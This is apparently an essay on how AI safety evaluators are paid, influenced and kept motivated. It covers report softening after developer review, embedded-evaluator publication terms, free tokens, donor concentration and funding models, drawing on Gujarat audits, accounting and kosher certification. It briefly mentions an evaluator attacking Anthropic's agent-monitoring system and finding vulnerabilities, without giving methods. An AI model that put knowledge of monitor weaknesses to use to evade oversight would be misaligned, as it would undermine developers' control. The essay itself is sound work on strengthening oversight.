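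The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which METR worked on with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, suggests the opposite. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the two organisations changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from the confidential information OpenAI redacted, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting. An evaluator can therefore soften a report to protect other evaluators' access as well as its own.

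A client can ask for the agreement between the evaluator and the developer, including any right to withdraw, and for a list of redactions with the reason for each. It can also require the evaluator to give its draft to a regulator or another trusted reader before the developer sees it. Comparing this draft with the published report would show what changed, but not what the evaluator left out of the draft because it expected an objection.

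### The dispute over what embedded evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access similar to that of its employees. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control."

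The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. On 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over publications, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators would pass information to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The account of the talks comes from unnamed people, so the published terms are a better guide to what the companies finally accepted.

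METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and CNA reports that it can also publicly question any redaction the company requires, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Evaluators in the second of Anthropic's three tiers have similar publication rights but less access.

This tier system creates a dependence of its own. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier and still needs approval to publish, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic may not intend to reward a favorable review, but SecureBio can't be sure of that while writing it. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance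 and asking someone outside the company to apply them.

OpenAI's terms restrict Apollo Research's evidence more than its conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's statement of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

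Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less. But it doesn't help with a problem Apollo never hears about because the employee who knew of it was not on the list.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees hesitate to approach an evaluator. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and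 a client should ask whether the evaluator had any.

Some protections for trade secrets can make evaluators more dependent on the developers they evaluate. Reuters reports that the parties discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with only one host has more to lose from offending it than an evaluator with four. The restriction would do less harm if it applied only to individual staff members, so that their organisation could still work with other developers.

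*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends terms closer to what Amodei promised. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, keep editorial control, and state whether any redaction is material to its conclusions. It would report serious unresolved problems to the developer's board, and eventually to a government body. A client other than the developer can judge the evaluator's signed contract against these recommendations.

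Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, though embedding an evaluator does not determine who pays it. Anthropic has since written that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but Accenture can meet that condition and still have its wider business with Anthropic to protect.

### Free tokens

METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free tokens from them, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

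A client should treat access to an unreleased model differently from free tokens for the evaluator's own research and engineering. The developer has to supply the access, just as a company has to open its books to an auditor, and the evaluator owes it nothing in return. The tokens are closer to a donation. An evaluator with $10 million in donations and $5 million worth of free tokens for general use gets a third of its resources from developers, even if its accounts show no money from them.

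In the running example, free tokens and better access raised a motivated evaluator's effort from 0.6 to 0.8. If the developer withdrew them, the evaluator's chance of missing a danger would rise from 20% to 40%. An evaluator that cares about its work is therefore sensible to accept free tokens, since refusing them on principle would make its tests worse.

The client can ask the evaluator to value its free tokens at public prices, separate those used for general research from those used to test the developers' own models, and name the developer that supplies the most. It can also ask how long the evaluator could continue at the same level if that developer stopped supplying tokens. A developer can reduce the dependence by granting a fixed token budget before the evaluation starts, with no right to cut it off before the report appears. Donors could also buy the tokens that evaluators use for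 general research, so that developers supplied only those needed to test their own models.

### Donors and their shared views

An evaluator funded by donations still has to satisfy its donors. METR's supporters include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled charitable funds, the UK AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. With this many sources, METR can probably survive losing any one of them, but it is hard to tell from the number of donors how much each one gives.

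*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal to the developers, leaving about 166 others, or a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators recurred across developers, and in some cases developers funded evaluators that tested their models. Funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

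The mapping covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose, so it gives little information about confidential work. It also counts evaluations without measuring their depth, and a client may learn more from one long investigation by METR than from ten standard tests by a developer. But the concentration matters when a client hires two evaluators to get independent opinions. If both rely on the same donor, they may also share methods and assumptions, and so miss the same dangers.

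Critics also worry that the donors think alike. Kalkar and colleagues repeat a warning that close ties between evaluators and developers' staff could produce an ideological "monoculture." Donors who fear catastrophe may choose evaluators who share that fear, and evaluators who want another grant have a reason not to disappoint their donors. Kalkar and colleagues also say the field concentrates on catastrophic risks and neglects the effects of AI in schools, workplaces and public services. Two of them run an initiative that tests AI in everyday use, so they would gain from a wider agenda.

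Kalkar and colleagues themselves argue that an evaluator can have values and still be fair. They ask that its commitments not determine its findings in advance, and that a record connect each finding to the evidence and decisions behind it. They draw on forensic science, where laboratories had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not prevent bias. A donor who fears a danger also has reason to want a thorough search for it, and a client can allow for a bias it knows about.

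This reply works better for findings than for the choice of questions. A critic can use the record to challenge a slanted conclusion, but the record contains nothing about questions the evaluator never asked. Pressure from donors probably has the most effect on which questions the evaluator asks, while pressure from developers affects what it publishes about them, so the two may not cancel out.

So the client should ask what fraction of the evaluator's income comes from its largest donor, and whether donors give general support or approve individual projects. It should also ask whether any large donor holds shares in a developer, since METR's rule about donations concerns developers' employees.

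### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

The best experiment on paying evaluators differently comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

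The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. Under the new system, the regulator's partners assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. After the audits, other technicians repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the factories, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

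Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system had distorted the reports of people who could do honest work.

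People who want developers to stop paying their own evaluators can cite this experiment, but it does not show that a flat fee works on its own. The experiment introduced the fixed central payment together with random assignment and back-checks, and the pay was no longer flat in the second year, so its design cannot separate the effects of these changes.

In the running example, the auditor has no reason to please a factory that neither chooses nor pays it, so it should be more honest about what it has found. But a self-interested auditor on a flat fee still gains nothing from measuring carefully, and only the back-checks give it a reason to do so. If this is right, a client that copied the central fee without the back-checks would get evaluators who honestly report the results of careless tests.

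Back-checks are also easier for pollution than for AI. A technician can measure the same chimney again, and a reading well above the limit is hard to dispute. An AI evaluator's clean report is harder to refute, because a second team can miss the danger too. The Gujarat results are therefore stronger evidence for an independent payer and random assignment than for how well re-testing will work for AI.

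### Pooled funds, levies and insurers

A pooled fund collects money from several developers and uses it to hire evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators that work with a single company, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies.

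A motivated evaluator needed $280,000 in the running example, so $10 million would pay for about 35 evaluations. Real evaluations may cost far more, but money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Anthropic's planned investment in its partnership with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest. A developer that contributes to a fund also gives up the choice of evaluator, which may matter more to it than the money.

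An evaluator paid from a voluntary fund still depends partly on the developers, because a company that disliked the evaluator could reduce or stop its contributions. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start such a fund. Kalkar and colleagues give a similar example from social media. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, through a trust that initially received $130 million over six years. The trust holds the contracts with the board's members, so Meta cannot simply dismiss them, but the board still relies on Meta to add money later.

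Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions compulsory. The American body that oversees the auditors of public companies is funded this way, through fees that the companies are legally required to pay. Under the proposal, a fund administrator would collect the fees and assign the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. A developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or lack of qualifications but could not pick a replacement. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block the repeat tests.

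This plan comes closest to the Gujarat system because it combines central payment, assignment by someone other than the developer, and re-testing, but it does not assign evaluators at random. Evaluators would submit plans, and a committee would either rotate the work among those that qualified or choose between them competitively. An evaluator would then depend on the committee's opinion for its next job. This could be useful if the committee judged evaluators by independent reviews of their work, because careful testing would then bring in more jobs. If the committee preferred evaluators who shared its ideas about risk, it could produce a more uniform field than several donors do now.

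Compulsory fees can also make the body that collects them dependent on the companies that pay. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the American drug regulator's reviews of their products, and Congress renews the arrangement every five years after the regulator negotiates with the industry. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a model for AI, but a body whose budget is negotiated with the companies has some reason to keep them satisfied. A fixed formula, such as a percentage of spending, would leave less to negotiate.

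Insurers, rather than developers, could pay evaluators. An insurer that pays for accidents wants the evaluator to find dangers, but a developer may not. Koivula and Tlaie trace insurers' role in safety testing to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. That association was the beginning of the TÜV organisations, which still test vehicles and equipment in Germany.

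This works only if the insurer covers enough of the damage. In the running example, raising effort from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the chance of a disaster within the year from 0.08% to 0.02% and raises the lowest fee an evaluator will accept by $300,000. The insurer saves that much on average only if it would have to pay at least $500 million after a disaster. With a coverage limit of $100 million, better testing saves it $60,000 on average, so it would rather pay for the cheaper evaluation.

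Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance and that insurers would need clear liability laws. Some insurers apparently don't want to cover AI risks, since Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude them from policies. An insurer has the right motive to choose a diligent evaluator, but it still has to work out which evaluators are diligent.

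### Paying by milestones

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators in stages, for example when they finish collecting data, deliver a package of evidence that others can inspect, and submit the final assessment. The administrator would accept the work if certified evaluators did it and either followed the approved plan or documented and justified any changes. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more problems.

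The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward a particular verdict. A developer that promises unconditional payment could still be suspected of doing so. Payment in stages also protects a small evaluator. If it has received $180,000 of a $300,000 fee before submitting its report, that money covers the cost of working at an effort of 0.6, and a dispute over the final payment will not ruin it.

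Milestone payments do little to raise effort, however. An evaluator can collect data with poor prompts, hand over well-organized evidence and submit the report on time. Like the documented minimum requirements, the payments can raise the minimum an evaluator must do, but they reward completing the plan, and an evaluator that cares only about money will complete it with as little effort as possible.

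A rigid plan could discourage a motivated evaluator. Suppose a tester notices something odd in the second week and wants to drop the remaining scheduled tests to pursue it. If doing so means asking permission and risking a late payment, the tester may keep to the schedule. The administrator could reserve perhaps a fifth of the budget for work outside the plan and require only an explanation afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues already want reports to separate planned tests from exploratory ones, so this reserve would fit their system.

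None of these ways of paying gives an evaluator access to a model. A developer that has paid a compulsory fee can still delay documents, limit interviews or claim that a log is confidential. Kalkar and colleagues would send such disputes to an arbitration authority whose decisions bind both sides. They would also let an evaluator report, as a valid result, that it had too little evidence to judge. A developer then could not get a clean report by withholding information, and the evaluator could point out the gap without accusing anyone of hiding a danger.

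## Judging whether motivation will hold as AI testing becomes an industry

Laws that require audits, or funds that pay for them, would bring many new clients to a field that is still very small. A client who has found a motivated evaluator in 2026 has to ask whether that organisation and its competitors will stay motivated after several years of rapid growth.

### How small the field is, and how fast its money is growing

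METR had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and about 35 according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, published in September. Its funding has grown much faster. In November 2025 METR was asking donors for about $15 million for 2026, split evenly among its three main workstreams. In August 2026 it reported $71 million in commitments, nearly five times as much. AI Engineer's *METR* says this money is meant to expand the organization's team and research. Some of it may be for later years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

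Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of researchers, not money, according to Business Standard. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions new researchers from top PhD programmes and strong interest from candidates. Both can be true if promising beginners are easier to find than experienced evaluators. METR also gains people already in the field, such as Ryan Greenblatt, known for his work at Redwood Research, whom it now lists among its technical staff. Moves like his strengthen METR without increasing the number of people in the field.

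Nobody seems to regularly count how many people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how much auditing capacity exists and how fast it is growing. They also suggest training graduate students and other academics, who could audit for extra income and experience. These recruits may be excellent testers, but their motives would differ from those of people who entered the field because they feared what AI might do.

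Investors have put large sums into other kinds of AI evaluation. LMArena (2026), a company that measures how well models serve ordinary users, announced raising $150 million. Within four months of launching its evaluation service, its annualized sales exceeded $30 million. Its customers, who include AI developers, use the results to improve their products, so they have good reason to want accurate results. But a developer that buys a test for dangerous abilities may only want to show that the test was done.

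### Which laws create buyers

Some developers already buy or host outside testing voluntarily. Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign its four agreements in November, though OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, six companies signed that accord to conduct independent evaluations. The accord is voluntary, so they could stop when testing becomes inconvenient. Demand created by law should last longer, but only some of the new laws create any.

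The table shows the situation in late 2026. Most of it comes from a review of American legislation that Kalkar and colleagues published in November.

| Measure | Status | Effect on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers must buy an audit every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In use since 2025, voluntary to sign | Signatories agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions |
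| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Would license organisations to assess frontier models |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Recognises qualified evaluators, but nobody has to hire one |
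| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | The state may select up to five evaluators for a pilot |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | Pays for no testing, but a state commission may study the idea |

Only Illinois and, for companies that sign it, the EU code require an outside evaluator. If ten companies fall under the Illinois law, it will create ten audits a year, and the FRONTIER AI Act would create twenty. That is few audits, but each covers how a company manages catastrophic risk, which takes more people than testing one model. The EU code excuses a developer that has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none, so a shortage of evaluators would also reduce demand for them.

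Demand could grow much further if lawmakers adopted the broader approach that Kalkar and colleagues recommend, in which evaluators examine high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, at the companies using it. A finding would apply only to the version and setting tested, so updates would require new work. Evaluators would gain many clients and depend less on a few developers, but they would need far more staff.

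A regulator or donor buys an evaluation to learn something, but a company that buys one because the law requires it may be happy with the cheapest report that complies. California's official recognition of evaluators doesn't solve this, because an evaluator can qualify and still do the minimum on each job. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners.

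### How growth lowers average effort

Suppose ten evaluators each test one model a year. Nine are motivated and work at an effort of 0.6, while the tenth does the minimum, 0.2, so average effort is 0.56. New money and laws then expand the field to forty evaluators, of whom sixteen are motivated and twenty-four do the minimum. Average effort falls to 0.36, although nobody works less hard than before. If an evaluator picked at random gives a model a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous is now 6.6%, up from 4.7%.

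The public may still be safer with forty evaluators than with ten, because poor tests are better than none as long as people don't rely on them too much. If developers release forty new models a year, four of them are dangerous. The ten original evaluators test ten models and find 0.56 of the dangerous ones on average, leaving 3.44 undiscovered. The forty evaluators test every model and find 1.44 on average, leaving 2.56.

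However, a developer may drop other precautions because of a clean report. If this makes a missed danger more than about 40% likelier to end in disaster, the larger field leads to more disasters than the smaller one did. Regulators should therefore not treat every registered evaluator's report as if it came from one of the original ten.

### How price competition drives out careful evaluators

Price competition can drive out careful evaluators even when there are plenty of them, because effort costs money. In the running example, the diligent evaluator needs $280,000 and the minimal one $120,000. A client that asks for bids receives two similar proposals at those prices and can't see the difference in effort.

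A devoted team could match the low bid by giving up what it could earn elsewhere. If it spent the whole fee on testing, its effort would reach 0.49, far better than 0.2. But it would lose $100,000 of other work on every job, and few organisations could do that for years.

A client that cares about finding dangers would pay for careful testing if it could recognise it. Suppose the client values full detection at $1 million. It gains $320,000 from a careful test priced at $280,000, and $80,000 from a minimal test priced at $120,000. But if it can't tell the two apart and offers $280,000, evaluators who do minimal tests will accept too. If 90% of evaluators are motivated to test carefully, the client still gains $280,000 on average. If only 40% are, it gains $80,000, the same as from knowingly buying a minimal test.

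If fewer than 40% of evaluators are motivated, the client should stop offering the higher fee. Careful evaluators then lose work, some leave, and the share of motivated ones falls further. George Akerlof described this process in a 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay enough for one, so owners of good cars stop selling. A company that only needs a certificate takes the $120,000 bid from the start.

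Liability could widen the price gap. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors have far less money than developers and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. An evaluator with almost nothing to lose can charge less than one with reserves to protect, which must charge for this risk or decline the job. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. This protection would help most if those practices included something that a minimal evaluator finds hard to imitate.

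### What donations and a fixed price change

If donors pay $160,000 towards each careful test, the diligent evaluator can match the minimal evaluator's bid of $120,000. Donors have to choose whom to support, though, because if they gave $160,000 to every evaluator, the minimal one could charge the client nothing and still make $40,000. Donors are better placed to make that choice than a client hiring for one job, because they can follow an organisation's research for years before giving it more.

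METR avoids the problem by charging nothing for its risk assessments. At the example's invented costs, $71 million would pay for about 250 careful tests, though real investigations may cost much more and METR also spends money on research. Donations don't rise automatically when a law creates new clients, so if the demand grew faster than donations, evaluators that charge their clients would do most of the new work.

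A regulator or a pooled fund could instead fix the fee at $280,000, which would stop minimal evaluators from undercutting careful ones. But that fee would pay each minimal evaluator $160,000 more than it needs, so more of them would enter the field. If developers still chose their evaluators, evaluators would compete by being quick and agreeable.

A fixed fee therefore works better with some control over who may enter. Suppose the certifying body used the five hidden proficiency tests from the earlier example and admitted only evaluators that found at least three of the planted dangers. About eleven of the sixteen motivated evaluators and one or two of the twenty-four minimal ones would pass. The motivated share would rise from 40% to 89%, and average effort would rise to 0.55. But only about twelve evaluators would remain, and a legislature that had just ordered hundreds of audits would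 be under pressure to lower the pass mark.

### Whether motivation spreads among colleagues

People also change after they join a field. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, model a labour market in which colleagues influence one another. Each firm employs two workers and produces something only if both make an effort. Some workers are motivated and others selfish, and the firm can't tell them apart. It can pay a fixed wage and hope for two motivated workers, or add a bonus that makes selfish workers try. The bonus demoralises motivated workers, who feel that the firm does not trust them.

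When a motivated and a selfish worker share a workplace, one may adopt the other's attitude, and the attitude that leaves people better off is more likely to spread. With 90% of workers motivated, a firm pays a fixed wage unless success is worth more than about 10.5 times a selfish worker's cost of effort. With 40% motivated, the limit is 2.4 times. As the motivated share falls, more firms pay bonuses, which make motivation less rewarding, so the share falls further. The share eventually reaches 100% if it starts above a certain level and zero if it starts below it.

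In this model, the share of motivated workers falls only when firms pay bonuses. More productive economies are likelier to lose their motivated workers, because firms with more to lose from an idle worker turn to bonuses sooner. Firms could have the same reason to use bonuses in AI testing, where a missed danger can be extremely expensive. If no firm can pay a bonus, however, the equations imply that motivated workers are always better off than selfish ones, so motivation spreads whatever the starting share.

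Whether motivation holds depends on how people judge who is better off. On a fee of $280,000, the diligent evaluator in the running example keeps $100,000 and gets satisfaction worth $360,000, while the minimal evaluator keeps $260,000 and gets none. The diligent evaluator is $200,000 better off if satisfaction is counted, but $160,000 worse off in money. New recruits can compare salaries more easily than satisfaction, so a field that admits many people interested mainly in money could lose its motivation even on fixed fees.

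Besley and Ghatak's work is theoretical, but a growing evaluator can take some practical advice from it. Recruits learn from the people they work with, so it helps to place them in teams where most members already work carefully. If METR doubled its staff in a year, half of them would have been there less than a year, and a team made up mostly of newcomers would probably develop its own habits.

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied a similar process in *Both eyes open* (2023). In their model, AI companies buy oversight from private regulators, the government rewards those regulators, and everyone tends to copy whatever has worked well for others. Rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour can fail, because companies learn to behave well when regulators are vigilant, and vigilant regulators then have nothing to catch and earn nothing. The paper recommends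 paying regulators every time, except when the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught.

This is close to a flat fee with a penalty for proven misses. In the running example, the threat of losing a $280,000 fee is too small. Even if every miss were exposed, a self-interested evaluator would have to lose $2 million per miss before it did more than the minimum. Revoking licences could still raise the share of motivated evaluators. If half of all misses came to light, 4% of minimal evaluators and 2% of motivated ones would lose their licence each year. After ten years, a third of the minimal evaluators would be gone, but so would nearly a fifth of the motivated ones.

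### What happened to American accountants

Accounting is the best-documented case of a profession that law helped turn into a large industry. In 1933 and 1934, Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to publish audited accounts. Stephen Zeff's *How the U.S. Accounting Profession Got Where It Is Today* (2003) describes how, for decades afterwards, professional rules stopped accountants from bidding against one another for audits, advertising, or approaching another firm's clients, and leading partners argued publicly about accounting principles.

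Antitrust authorities objected to these restrictions. The profession dropped its ban on competitive bidding in 1972 and its bans on advertising and soliciting clients by the end of the decade. Companies shopped around for cheaper audits, and audit firms looked to consulting for growth. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, estimated in 2000 that consulting and similar services had risen from 13% of the largest firms' revenue in 1981 to about half in 1999. Zeff argues that commercial values displaced professional ones.

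Audits had been compulsory for nearly forty years before price competition took hold, so a law that requires companies to buy AI tests need not ruin the profession by itself. Zeff's history fits the price calculation better than it fits the change in mix. But nobody measured audit quality in the 1950s, so he cannot show how much it fell. Auditors also made serious mistakes before the profession turned commercial. In 1938, for example, investigators found that much of the inventory reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist.

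Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Andersen's finances only partly support this. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, $27 million of it for non-audit services, but that was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion. A client that checked only the firm's total income would have missed the partners' stake in the Enron account.

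Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted consulting and moved the job of hiring the auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board. The act also made the lead partner step down from an account after five years. Accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another until then, but the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors read the files of past audits and can punish firms.

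Some evidence suggests that inspection works. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that American inspectors could examine with others whose governments kept the inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. But compulsory inspection hasn't made audits reliably good. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, although they deliberately choose many risky ones. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to pay $50 million partly because its staff had used stolen information about which audits the inspectors would review.

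Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI auditors, with members from outside both industries and approval from several governments. The board could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It would have to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect, as the KPMG case shows. It would also need staff as skilled as the people they inspect, so it would have to recruit from the same small field.

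### Why kosher certification kept its standards

Kosher food certification in the United States improved as it became an industry. Timothy Lytton's *Kosher* (2013) describes an early twentieth-century meat trade notorious for fraud, price-fixing, racketeering and even murder. Independent certification agencies then introduced common standards, training and internal checks. By the time Lytton wrote, more than 300 certifiers served a market worth over $12 billion a year, with about 12 million consumers, of whom only about 8% were religious Jews.

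Food companies pay the agencies that certify them, an arrangement that causes much worry in AI evaluation. But religious consumers keep track of which certifiers are strict and avoid products with a symbol they don't trust. A lax certificate is therefore worth less to the food company, so an agency gains little by lowering both its price and its standards.

Certifiers also depend on one another. A biscuit factory certified by one agency may buy flavouring certified by another, and if the flavouring isn't kosher, neither are the biscuits, so each agency has a reason to examine the others' work. Inspectors get their wages from the agency rather than directly from the factory. Many also share the religious duty that the rules serve, and their community would disapprove if they neglected it.

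AI testing lacks attentive final customers because most people who use a model don't know who tested it. Insurers, and governments that buy AI systems, could partly fill this gap. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, particularly in health and defence. A hospital system that refused reports from careless evaluators would give developers a commercial reason to hire careful ones, but it would first have to learn which evaluators are careful.

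Evaluators could also come to depend on one another's work. If lawmakers adopted Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, an evaluator examining a bank's use of a model would need to know what earlier evaluators had found in the model itself. It would then have a reason to question a report that lacked detail, much as a biscuit certifier questions a flavouring supplier's certificate. At present, companies that adopt AI rarely receive enough information from the developer for such a check.

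Mistakes in food are also much easier to detect than an AI evaluator's omissions. An inspector can return unannounced, read the delivery records and recognise a forbidden ingredient. Even so, in 2006 a kosher butcher in Monsey, New York, turned out to have been selling repackaged non-kosher chicken to a very observant community. If the comparison holds, careful buyers and mutual checking would slow a decline in AI testing but probably wouldn't prevent it.

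### Recognising a decline in an organisation

A client that works with the same evaluator for years can watch for changes across the organisation, such as rising staff turnover, particularly among people who joined before the field became well paid. But they may have left because a developer offered them three times the salary, or to start another evaluator. Five departures from a team of 35 are 14% of the staff, but that many people can easily leave in a year by chance. The client learns more from asking where people went and why.

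The evaluator may also stop doing work that nobody pays for. METR has done such work, releasing Hawk, its software for running evaluations, for others to use and publishing a note on how its modelling assumptions affected its time-horizon results. An evaluator that stops such work may be losing interest in anything except fees, or it may have more evaluations than it can handle, as could happen to every good evaluator when the Illinois audits begin.

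There is no obvious safe limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees two years in a row, but an evaluator that divided its business equally among six developers would already get about 17% from each. The client should therefore look at whether the share is rising and, given what happened at Andersen, at how much the responsible team or office depends on the developer.

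A drop in unwelcome findings could mean that evaluators are making less effort or that models have become safer. Over fifty evaluations, a diligent evaluator working at 0.6 has a 19% chance of finding at most one danger, compared with 74% for one making the minimal effort of 0.2. A client that started with even odds should put the chance of minimal effort at about 79% after such a record. But if models have become safer and only one in twenty is dangerous, even the diligent evaluator has a 55% chance of such a record. Published reports can also mislead, since some evaluators can't publish without the developer's permission. The client should ask how many problems the evaluator reported to the developer, including any that weren't made public.

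None of these signs proves that someone shirked on a particular test. An organisation whose share of motivated testers has fallen from 90% to 40% still does four tests in ten with full effort, and an excellent organisation can assign a tired or indifferent tester to the next job. The client can reduce this uncertainty by naming the lead testers in the contract and asking what each has done in the past year. If several signs appear together and the evaluator can't explain them, the client has good reason to hire someone else next time. Withholding the fee for finished work isn't justified, because it would punish careful testers along with careless ones.
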